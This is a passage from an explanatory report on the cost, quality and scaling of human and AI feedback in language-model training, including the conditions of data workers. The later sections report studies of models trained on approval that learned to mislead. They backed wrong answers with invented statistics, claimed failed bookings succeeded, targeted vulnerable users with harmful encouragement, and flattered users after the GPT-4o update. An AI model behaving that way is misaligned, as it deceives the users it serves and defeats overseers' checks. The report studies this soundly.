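The human and AI feedback data differ in who wrote the responses as well as in who judged them. The human summarization data dates from 2020, and the models began by imitating its preferred summaries. A model from the mid-2020s may write better summaries to imitate. When Lee and colleagues kept the responses the same and changed only the labels, human and AI feedback worked equally well. The only human dataset that matched the AI data in Banerjee and colleagues' experiment, HelpSteer3, is also the newest, from 2025. Training on another human dataset, built from Reddit votes, made all three models worse, but nobody had asked those voters which comment was more helpful.

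The scoring may also have favoured synthetic data. For summaries, the judge that labelled the synthetic pairs and the judge that scored the final models had prompts that share whole passages. Both prompts list coverage, accuracy and coherence as criteria and give less weight to fluent sentences. Models trained on synthetic data therefore learned criteria close to those used to score them, while the people who labelled summaries in 2020 followed different guidelines. The two prompts have less in common for helpfulness, the task on which models trained on human data caught up. Length is unlikely to explain the advantage of synthetic data, because models trained on it wrote shorter responses than those trained on human data.

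Banerjee and colleagues did check the scoring judge against people. Two of the authors each marked 50 comparisons per task, using the judge's instructions.

| Agreement | Helpfulness | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two people | 80% | 60% |
| Judge and first person | 72% | 78% |
| Judge and second person | 76% | 66% |

The judge agreed with each of the two people about as often as they agreed with each other. But with 50 comparisons, each agreement rate could be off by about 12 percentage points either way. On summaries, the two people agreed barely more often than the roughly 50% expected from guessing, so their ratings didn't provide a reliable standard for assessing the judge.

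The price per human example comes from a 2022 project that paid crowd workers at least $60,000 to try to provoke a chatbot into harmful responses, which is different work from comparing summaries. But varying the price from $1.00 to $1.60 changed none of the conclusions. On summarization, 10,000 human examples produced worse models than the best synthetic runs, regardless of price. On helpfulness, the 10,000 human examples that matched the synthetic results would cost $6,700 even at Lee and colleagues' price of 67 cents each, nearly seven times the largest synthetic budget.

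Each result is the average of only two training runs, though the two runs mostly gave similar results. All the trained models have 7 or 8 billion parameters. There is good evidence that, for small models and everyday tasks, a few hundred dollars should go to synthetic data first. The evidence doesn't show where the gains from synthetic data would level off with a stronger writer and judge.

### Models that watch robots

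Vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, can rate clips of robots. In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), Luu, Lee and colleagues gave Google's Gemini a written description of the task and images from a clip. Gemini described what the agent was doing, then rated it on a scale such as "very bad" to "very good". The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings using White and colleagues' method.

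One reason for choosing ratings over comparisons was that a vision-language model, shown two equally bad clips, often reports a difference that isn't there. An earlier method let the model answer "unsure" and discarded those pairs, which wasted the queries.

Gemini's ratings had the familiar class imbalance, so Luu and colleagues made sure that every training batch included clips from all the rating classes. To limit the damage from wrong ratings, they replaced the cross-entropy loss with the sum of the absolute errors in the class probabilities, which works out as

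loss = 2 × (1 − P(c))

where P(c) is the probability the reward model gives to the class Gemini chose. Suppose that probability is 0.02 because the rating is a mistake. Cross-entropy gives a loss of 3.9, and it would keep rising without limit as the probability approached zero. The new loss is 1.96 and can never exceed 2, so a few absurd ratings can't dominate the training. Agents trained this way outperformed agents trained with earlier vision-language methods in simulated navigation and robot control.

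*RoboReward* (2026) trains vision-language models specifically to score robots, using 45,000 scored episodes. The models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, scored episodes more accurately than much larger general-purpose ones. People checked the progress scores of the 2,800 real-robot episodes in the test set so that the models could be tested against reliable scores.

### Marking every step of an agent's run

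A language model agent may take dozens of steps to buy something on a website, so it is hard to tell from the final success or failure which steps deserve credit. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, have a model read each finished run and mark which requirements of the task each step met, broke or repaired. A fixed formula turns the marks into rewards.

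Suppose the agent must buy a lotion in a given size and scent, below a given price. Size and scent depend on having the right product, but price stands alone. With all four requirements met, progress is 1. If the agent then switches to a body wash, the product counts for 0, size and scent are each discounted to e⁻¹ = 0.37, and price still counts in full:

progress = (0 + 0.37 + 0.37 + 1) / 4 = 0.43

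Each step's reward is the change in progress, so this step's reward is −0.57 and the reward for switching back is +0.57. In most of their runs, Chen and colleagues limited the reward for a step to between −0.3 and +0.3.

In a text game of household chores, the marks raised a 1.5-billion-parameter agent's success rate from 86.9% to 96.9%. A larger agent, which already succeeded 98.1% of the time, gained half a percentage point. Each figure comes from a single training run. On a question-answering task, the step rewards alone eventually produced an agent that kept searching and never answered. The method worked there only after Chen and colleagues added terms that pushed the agent to answer.

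The annotating model added little time to training. A training step took 340–420 seconds with it and 270–400 without it. In the household game, the model read only the failed runs, about 116 per step at first and 14 later. If a person needed two minutes per run, reading 116 runs would take nearly four hours. A smaller model trained to copy the annotating model's marks did just as well.

### Checkable answers

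For some tasks, nobody needs to judge the responses. If a maths problem has a known answer, a program can compare the agent's final answer with it and give a reward of 1 or 0. For code, the program runs a set of tests. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls this reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, and Chen and colleagues describe it as the standard way to train language model agents.

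A common algorithm, GRPO, has the policy attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts with one another:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right attempts get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58, so training makes the right attempts more likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the policy learns nothing from them. The problems therefore have to be hard enough that the current policy sometimes fails.

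People's work moves from judging outputs to writing problems, answers and tests. An answer key also stays useful for longer than a set of comparisons. Raters on Llama 2 had to judge new responses whenever the policy changed, but the correct answer to a problem stays the same. The problems become too easy, though, and people then have to write harder ones.

A test is a programmed reward function, so it has the same weakness that led people to use ratings. A program that passes every test may still do the wrong thing in a case no test covers. An agent can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning and receive the full reward.

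### Rubrics

Most of what people want from a chatbot can't be checked against a known correct answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which has the same title as the survey, describes rubrics as a way to extend this kind of training to such tasks. A rubric is a list of specific things that a good response should contain or avoid, often with points attached. An expert can write one for each prompt, and a model judge then checks every response against it.

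For a question about a medicine, a doctor might give 5 points for the correct maximum dose, 3 for a warning about liver disease and 2 for plain language. A response that gives the right dose in plain language but omits the warning gets 7 out of 10, so its reward is 0.7. The points show that the dose matters more than the style, which comparisons can't show. The doctor writes the rubric once, and the judge can apply it to thousands of attempts.

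Hakimi and colleagues' study suggests why specific questions help. In a pilot, people who answered one overall question about each comment barely agreed, scoring 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then asked separately whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed them negatively. Agreement in the next pilot was 0.49, though on a slightly different measure. GPT-5.2 also flagged fewer comments as hostile when asked two questions (21.8%) than when asked one (30.2%). Its labels trained a better classifier than human labels did only when it was asked two questions. Those labels cost $28, compared with $316 for the human labels.

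Rubrics, like tests, leave gaps. If no item penalizes invented references, a response can include them without losing points, and a policy trained against the same rubric for long enough may learn to do so. Writing a good rubric also takes someone who knows the subject, and that person's time costs far more than a crowd worker's.

### What people still supply

Much of a model's skill as a judge comes from earlier human work. When Bai and colleagues had their judge explain its reasoning, they used a model already trained on human comparisons of helpfulness. People also write the judge's instructions. Lee and colleagues' detailed prompt for judging summaries defines coherence, accuracy and coverage much as Stiennon and colleagues' earlier guidelines for human raters did.

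People still check the results. Lee and colleagues had three raters judge each of about 2,000 sets of responses to find out whether AI labels had worked. Bai and colleagues collected more than 18,000 comparisons from crowd workers to evaluate models trained on harm labels made without human raters. Hakimi and colleagues found that a model's labels could replace human ones for training, but they established this using 1,200 comments, each labelled by several people.

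The 2026 survey treats an AI judge as a cheap, possibly biased stand-in for people, which suggests combining many AI labels with a few human ones. Suppose a judge prefers a new model's responses in 60% of 10,000 pairs. People then label a random 500 of those pairs and prefer the new model in 55% of them, compared with 62% for the judge on the same 500. The judge therefore overestimates how often people prefer the new model by 7 points, and the corrected estimate for all the pairs is 53%. If the judge and the people disagree on a quarter of the pairs, that estimate is still uncertain by about 4 points either way, so the new model may be no better than the old one. Quadrupling the human labels to 2,000 would halve the uncertainty, while adding another 10,000 AI labels would barely change it.

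## 2023 to 2026: who does the rating and what is spent on it

A growing share of the people who write, judge and check training data are graduates and professionals working by the hour. One start-up's chief executive told Goldman, in *The hidden reason AI costs are soaring* (2024), that the standard for usable data had risen within a couple of years from middle-school level to high school, college and then expert level. By October 2026, experts made up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British data-work platform, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off office workers, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs elsewhere, and recent graduates with advanced degrees and few prospects.

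Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 of these workers for *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026), a report for The Verge and New York Magazine (in Chinese, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, 2026). Most of the jobs it describes are more elaborate than choosing between two responses. Some people wrote rubrics, and others graded the rubrics or used them to mark responses. Some wrote "stumpers", tasks that the current model fails. In the largest projects, teams of lawyers, bankers or consultants role-played the staff of an invented company and produced a hundred or more documents for it. A second team then used the documents to devise tasks that the model would fail.

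Pay varies enormously. The lower rates here come from Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*.

| Date | Workers | Work | Pay per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported in 2023 | Contractors in Kenya, for OpenAI | Identifying violent and abusive content | Under $2 | Fraizer |
| 2025 | Generalist raters in the US, for Google | Rating and rewriting responses | From $16 | Fraizer |
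| 2025 | "Super raters" in the US, for Google | The same kind of work | $20 or more | Fraizer |
| Reported in March 2026 | Copywriters, for the data company Mercor | Writing prompts, responses and rubrics | From $45 | Dzieza |
| October 2026 | Software engineers | Helping to train models | Up to $120 | PYMNTS |
| October 2026 | Condensed matter physicists | Helping to train models | $170 | PYMNTS |
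| October 2026 | Civil rights lawyers | Helping to train models | Up to $400 | PYMNTS |

The last four rows show advertised rates, and the lawyers' $400 is unusually high. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, puts the going rate for specialised professionals at $100 or more. Google's super raters usually have a master's degree or a doctorate, but earn well below the US average for people with those degrees.

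Raters took about two minutes to compare two summaries in 2020. A two-minute judgement costs 53 cents at $16 an hour and $13.33 at $400 an hour.

### Labelling for a filter

TIME reported in 2023 that OpenAI's contractors in Kenya identified violent and abusive content, and that their labels helped to make ChatGPT less toxic. Companies use labels like these to train a classifier, a program that recognises unwanted text so that it can be kept away from the model or its users. The labels record what a text contains, while ratings record how well a model did. The 40 or so contractors who ranked responses for InstructGPT did a separate job, so the Kenyan rate can't be used to estimate what those rankings cost.

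People who label data for content filters see disturbing material all day. The Kenyan workers also labelled content for Meta, and they lost their jobs when they tried to organise. In the US, Rachael Sawyer helps train Google's AI to filter out hateful and violent content, including child sexual abuse material. Her employer sent her a waiver acknowledging that the work could harm her mental health. She didn't sign it, and Fraizer reports that her working conditions stayed the same.

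Content moderators at the same firm have to be 97% accurate but are not allowed to ask each other many questions. That limit seems at odds with the accuracy requirement, because the researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' study agreed far more often after they had discussed their comparisons.

### Google's contracted raters

Sawyer works for GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary whose US staff rate responses from Google products such as the Gemini chatbot. GlobalLogic hired its first 25 super raters in May 2023, and by that summer it was hiring up to 20 people a week. It also used staffing agencies, whose workers earned about two-thirds as much as their colleagues. In early 2025 GlobalLogic laid off hundreds of people, and the number of raters fell from about 1,800 in January to 1,400 in May. A union organiser estimates that Google relies on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors,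 but no official figure is public.

*Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025) describes a complaint that the Alphabet Workers Union filed in February 2025 with the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces workers' right to organise. The union alleges that GlobalLogic banned talk of wages on its internal forums and fired Ricardo Levario, a former schoolteacher, for starting such conversations. In a recording, a manager encourages staff to share memes and jokes but calls pay and days off "more of a one-on-one thing". According to Fraizer, GlobalLogic later fired at least two more workers who had spoken up about conditions or the union. The company declined to comment for that article. Google replied that Hitachi employs these people and is responsible for their conditions, though Google audits its suppliers.

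A related case may weaken that defence. In April 2026 the labour board ruled that Google had illegally refused to bargain with writers and design analysts who work for it through Accenture, as Bloomberg Government's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026) explains. The board treated the two companies as joint employers. Google plans to appeal, according to Smith's *Google Will Appeal NLRB's Joint Employer Ruling* (2026). The decision doesn't cover the raters, who would probably have to bargain with each contractor separately. Google could also respond to a union's success by ending the contract.

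### Work that stops without warning

Professionals on hourly contracts can earn far more than Google's raters, but they are less sure how long the work will last. A former journalist Dzieza interviewed, called Katya in the report, joined several hundred others on a Mercor project. Mercor paused it two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. A later project was almost identical but paid $8 an hour less and also required her to make the model fail, with no extra time. Nearly everyone in the report described rising demands, shorter time limits and falling pay.

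A screenwriter whose essay Longreads features was hired for and fired from seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor replied that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change".

Unpaid work is harder to see because the workers hide it. Mercor's contractors have to install monitoring software, and they may not be paid for time it classes as unproductive. Chris, a television writer, saw colleagues disappear after they overran a time limit. He started switching the timer off while he read the instructions, and worked unpaid whenever a task took too long. The companies say they need the software to record hours accurately and to stop people from using AI.

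Monitoring doesn't always stop workers from using chatbots. One retail specialist had to write prompts that a model couldn't answer, and her time limit fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her prompt so that they couldn't answer it. Shortening the time limit probably made the data worse as well as cheaper, because the customer was paying for human expertise and got a chatbot's suggestions.

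The other large data companies face disputes too. Euronews' *Зачем Big Tech знать, над чем вы работаете?* (2026) reports an accusation that Scale AI spied on its AI trainers. Proposed class actions in California, against Scale AI in December 2024 and Surge AI in May 2025, allege that the companies wrongly classed workers as independent contractors, who have no right to a minimum wage or overtime under US federal law.

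Data workers can be poor even when their hourly rates are high. Futurism cites a study led by the labour researcher Tim Newman in which about 86% of data workers had struggled to pay their bills in the previous year, and nearly a quarter relied on public assistance such as food stamps. It also describes a woman with a PhD who was living on food stamps when she applied for a Mercor job at $55 an hour. A worker who got ten 40-hour weeks at that rate in a year would earn $22,000 from the job.

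### The companies in between

Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 to match engineers with employers. The company moved into training data because AI developers kept asking for experts. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70% more than a year earlier. About 91% of that came from companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. These figures come from a financial document reported by The Information and cited in 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*.

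Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would be about $410 million for the half-year. According to Dzieza, about 30,000 people work on its platform each week, so their pay would average roughly $525 a week. That is about five hours' work at $100 an hour, or twelve at $45. The number of workers may have grown along with revenue, which would make the average lower.

In November 2026, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Its chief executive describes more than five million experts in its network "getting paid to train frontier AI models" (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). But even if Mercor's weekly workforce had doubled since the spring, only about 1 in every 100 of these experts would be working in any given week.

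Mercor's dependence on a few customers is a risk for the company as well as for its workers. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July. In July Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up its chief executive had backed, according to Dina's *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (2026). Deeptune recreates workplace software so that agents can practise in it. Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor is also planning an office in Asia and hopes to sell to Chinese model developers.

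In December 2026, Scale AI, which Meta backs, cut dozens of jobs from the team that refines models for developers such as OpenAI and Google, and it is reorganising around business and government customers (Faisal, 2026, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*). The company said it was still investing in the business. Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 workers with degrees. Surge AI, which concentrates on comparisons and expert judgements, advertises a workforce that includes Supreme Court litigators and musicians with platinum records. Investors are still funding smaller firms such as Snorkel AI, which raised $350 million in September at a valuation of $3.5 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*).

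### Does human data cost more than computing?

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimated that labelling cost about 3.1 times as much as computing for the leading models of 2024. They divided the total estimated revenue of the main data companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, by the total publicly reported computing costs of models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B.

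The computing total includes only marginal costs, meaning the cost of each model's final training run. It leaves out earlier experiments and failed runs, and the cost of building data centres. Zhu and Kang say this, but they don't narrow the labelling total in the same way. A data company's revenue includes work for research that never reached a released model, evaluations, and labels for other kinds of AI such as self-driving cars. Zhu and Kang also name none of Google's models, although Google buys from these companies.

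The revenue of the four companies named also leaves out some spending on human data, because it excludes GlobalLogic's raters and people whom AI developers employ directly. But the computing costs left out, for experiments and discarded runs, are probably much larger. If they brought total computing to more than 3.1 times the cost of the final runs, computing would be the bigger expense even if all the vendors' revenue had paid for these models' data.

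The growth figure is less believable. Zhu and Kang write that labelling costs rose 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs rose 1.3-fold. Scale AI had revenue of about $870 million in 2024. If its revenue had grown at the same rate as the total, it would have been less than $10 million in 2023, when Scale AI was already a large, established supplier.

Zhu and Kang say that Mercor largely drives the result, and that they don't expect such growth to continue. They probably reached the result by averaging each company's growth rate. If one company grew from $1 million to $100 million and another from $435 million to $870 million, the average growth would be 51-fold, but their combined revenue would have only a little more than doubled, from $436 million to $970 million.

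### Two cases with an assumed price

Zhu and Kang also looked at two models with published training costs. MiniMax-M1 is a reasoning model from a Chinese company, and SkyRL-SQL turns plain-language questions into database queries. For both, they assumed that a human-made training example costs about $100.

| | MiniMax-M1 | SkyRL-SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | $500,000 | $360 |
| Training examples | About 140,000 | 600 |
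| Examples at $100 each | $14 million | $60,000 |
| Labelling cost divided by computing cost | 28 | 167 |
| Price per example at which the two costs are equal | $3.57 | $0.60 |

The last row shows that the ratio of labelling to computing costs depends heavily on the price assumed for each example. Zhu and Kang point out that even at $10 an example instead of $100, labelling would still cost about 3 times as much as computing in one case and 17 times as much in the other. But at $1.30, the price Banerjee and colleagues used for a human comparison, MiniMax's examples would cost $182,000, well under half its computing bill.

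The assumed price of $100 per problem is reasonable for new problems written by experts, because it buys about an hour of a professional's time and a problem with a checkable answer takes longer to write than a comparison takes to make. It is far too high for problems copied from existing collections or generated by another model. MiniMax doesn't report what it paid, so the $14 million is only what the data might have cost.

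The computing figures are also unusually low because they cover only the last stage of training. MiniMax spent its $500,000 on reinforcement learning for a model it had already built. The $360 figure also excludes the cost of building the original model, and training a competitive language model from scratch would cost far more.

### Company accounts

The research group Epoch AI has broken down the spending of three AI developers. Its figures have no separate line for human data, but they put an upper limit on that spending. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

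| Company and period | R&D computing | Running models for users | Staff and everything else | Staff and everything else, as a share of R&D computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,100 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 71% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 142 | 38 | 134 | 94% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 183 | 9 | 120 | 66% |

These companies spent more on research computing than on everything in the "staff and everything else" column. That column also includes engineers, offices and marketing, so human data must have cost much less than the column's total. The hypothetical $14 million for MiniMax-M1 would be about a tenth of what MiniMax spent on R&D computing in those nine months.

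The Anthropic row is the least certain because it relies on press reports of the company's projections. Epoch AI also assumed that the reported cost of training models was all for computing. If that figure included payments for data, the limit wouldn't hold. The two Chinese companies published their accounts when they went public, but they may buy less human data than American developers.

Newer figures for human data are larger but don't bring the ratio back to 3.1. *The invisible labor of AI*, an entry for the Online Journalism Awards, mentions an estimated cost of $10 billion a year for the data and workers that Mercor supplies to AI developers. Mercor's revenue from all model developers was only about $560 million in the first half of 2026, so the estimate, if it is right at all, must be for the whole market. That would be about two and a half times what Anthropic alone spent on R&D computing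 in 2025. Mercor's half-year revenue was a little over a quarter of Anthropic's average half-year spending on R&D computing in 2025.

Zhu and Kang are still right on the narrower point that a small team fine-tuning an existing model on new expert-written examples can easily spend more on people than on computing, though the evidence suggests that companies building frontier models don't. They recommend that anyone tracking the inputs to AI also track the cost of human data, and better records would settle much of the question of how the two costs compare.

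### Cheaper ratings, bigger bills

Spending on people can rise even as the price of a simple rating falls sharply, because developers shift the money to work that models can't yet do. Suppose a developer bought a million human comparisons in 2023 at $1 each. In 2026 a model makes them instead for a cent each, or $10,000 in total. The developer then commissions 20,000 rubrics, each of which takes a professional two hours at $100 an hour. Its spending on people has risen from $1 million to $4 million.

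The rubrics may still be better value. If a model judge uses each rubric to mark 1,000 responses, the $4 million covers 20 million marks, at 20 cents each plus the cost of running the judge.

Some human work also becomes more expensive as models improve. Suppose an expert paid $100 an hour takes an hour to write each task, and the purpose is to collect tasks the model fails. If the model fails half of them, each one collected costs $200. If it fails only one in ten, each costs $1,000, because the expert has to write ten tasks to get one that the model fails.

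Programming is partly an exception, since a program can often check whether code works. Financial analysis and advertising copy have no such test, and Dzieza reports that AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who can write down what good work looks like. Some researchers think simulated workplaces, such as those Deeptune builds, could replace part of this human feedback. Mercor forecasts that model developers will supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030, though they could still pay it more than they do now if its total revenue grows enough.

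## 2022 to 2026: where more ratings stop helping

A fixed set of ratings supports only a limited amount of training. As a policy learns to score well with a reward model, its true quality first rises and then falls, because it starts to exploit the reward model's errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this effect, called overoptimization, develops.

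Doing this with people would have taken far too many comparisons, so Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then trained policies against the smaller models and checked the results with the large one.

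### The curve and its peak

For reinforcement learning, the results fitted

true reward = d(a − b log d)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the reward model, and d is the square root of the divergence from the starting policy. The divergence is the average of ln(π/π₀) over the policy's own responses, and the drift penalty is based on this same quantity. A divergence of 20 on a 100-token response means the policy makes each token about 22% more likely, on average, than the starting policy does.

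Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.4.

| d | Divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |

The true reward peaks where its slope, a − b log d − b, equals zero. This happens at d = e^(a/b − 1), which here is e^1.5 or about 4.5, and the true reward there is b × d = 1.79. At e times that distance, the policy is no better than when it started, although its score from the small reward model may still be rising.

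Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. If each score were the true quality plus independent noise, higher-scoring responses would still be better on average, just by less than the difference in their scores.

Larger reward models delayed the fall in true reward. As the models grew, *a* stayed about the same and *b* shrank smoothly. If *b* drops from 0.4 to 0.35 in the example, the peak moves to 6.4 and the best true reward rises by a quarter, to 2.24.

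The number of labels also mattered, though its effect was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, all improved with more data, and larger models generally improved faster. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference. The drift penalty worked like stopping training earlier and didn't raise the true reward at any given distance from the starting model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

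Fresh labels can help more than a bigger batch of old ones. If a developer splits the training into k rounds and fits a new reward model before each, the formula gains an extra term, b × d × log k. This assumes that every round starts a new curve with the same a and b, in which case four rounds would quadruple the highest reward. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down beyond some number of rounds, but the benefit of fresh labels may explain why Meta collected new comparisons before each round of training Llama 2.

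DPO doesn't use a reward model but still has the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of true reward.

### What ten times as many comparisons buy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for the formula that Gao and colleagues had lacked for the number of comparisons, M. A 70-billion-parameter reward model acted as the rater, and they trained much smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. Each small model then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts. The highest true reward it could reach followed

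gain = constant + slope × √(ln M)

The theory behind this treats training as a search for the best response in a random sample. M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, and the best response improves very slowly as the sample grows. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 100 responses is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 10,000 is only about 3.9 above.

The table shows how much √(ln M) grows with each tenfold increase in comparisons, and what the extra comparisons would cost at Lee and colleagues' 67 cents each. The last row goes beyond the range of the experiment.

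| Comparisons | Growth in √(ln M) | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.41 | $6,030 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.36 | $60,300 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 0.32 | $603,000 |

Each step takes ten times as many ratings as the one before and brings slightly less improvement. For the smallest reward model, plain ln M explained 99.0% of the variation, against 99.2% for the full formula, so the exact formula is uncertain. The flattening is much clearer, since a straight line explained only 57%.

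Real projects may do worse than this because developers have to guess where the peak is, whereas Aouad and colleagues used the true rewards to decide how many responses each model should choose from. Projects may do better if they label new behaviour as the policy changes, which the experiment didn't test because all its comparisons covered responses from the starting policy.

### Raters approve what looks right

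In both experiments, the labels were correct by definition or had only random errors. People also make systematic mistakes, which a policy can learn to exploit.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this in two tasks. In the first, 35 people had to decide which of two answers to a question about a passage was correct. They had three minutes to read the passage, which was about 5,000 tokens long, and a model's argument for one of the answers, and then decide. In the second, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. They could run it and write their own tests.

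Wen and colleagues trained the models on automatic rewards meant to resemble human approval. For the questions, they tried one reward model built from judgements of similar arguments and another built from ordinary users' choices between chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
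|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed the models' accuracy. The trained models backed wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments, and wrote tangled programs that passed every test the students thought of. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they weren't being lazy.

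In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later checked the code and found that the training program had cut off the passages so early that GPT-4o judged 86–88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward models never saw the passages. A policy trained this way can learn to sound convincing but not to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues gave the policy and the reward model the full text, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

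They reran only one of the three setups, and without human raters. They also found shortened prompts in the programming task, but didn't test whether fixing them changes the result. So the study is poor evidence about ordinary training, where the policy and the reward model can usually see what they need. It is more relevant to work that raters cannot practically check.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar trade-off. After a model was trained on feedback, more than 80% of its responses got the top satisfaction rating, but it also made more unverified claims and more often used true statements to mislead.

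### Thumbs from users

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, and think the danger is greater when the approval comes from users instead of paid raters. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already run an experiment on this, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot with KTO over several rounds, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

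In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had worked, or to talk them out of the trip by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

In another setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as a temptation to use drugs. Even when only 2% of users rewarded it for encouraging the urge, the chatbot learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A developer who read 50 random conversations would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing none with these vulnerable users.

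Adding safety examples to the training data did little to stop this, though it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Using a model judge to filter out bad conversations worked better, but sometimes left subtler manipulation in place.

Targeting was easier in the simulation than it would be in reality, because another model had written hints into each vulnerable user's description that they were gullible or overdependent. But the users honestly rated what they liked, so more ratings would only have trained the chatbot to behave the same way more reliably. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating hindsight before collecting feedback, so that a rating can reflect how the advice turned out.

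In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

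The usual checks did not reveal the problem. The automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release, and promised to test for flattery in future and to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

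OpenAI calls this an early assessment and doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes. But a shortage of ratings was clearly not the problem, since OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

### From four seconds to an hour

A rater can compare two robot clips in about four seconds, but today's agents produce spreadsheets, legal memos and whole programs, which take much longer to judge.

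*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. Its tasks come from 44 occupations and take an expert seven hours on average. Experts in each field compared the models' work with a human professional's, and a single comparison took over an hour. Each model needed nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 comparisons, which is about a year of full-time work for one person. At $100 an hour, evaluating one model would cost about $200,000.

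Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentHorizon* that reviewers spent 212.5 hours checking 850 recordings, or 15 minutes per recording, for computer tasks such as editing a logo across two programs. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) gives agents software projects that would take an expert 40 to 400 hours.

The next table gives the estimated cost of these judgements. The hourly rates are assumptions based on what similar workers earn. The last row is also based on the assumption that checking takes a seventh as long as doing the work, which is roughly the ratio in GDPval.

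| What the rater judges | Time | Pay per hour | Cost of one | Cost of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two robot clips | 4 seconds | $7.25 | $0.008 | $81 |
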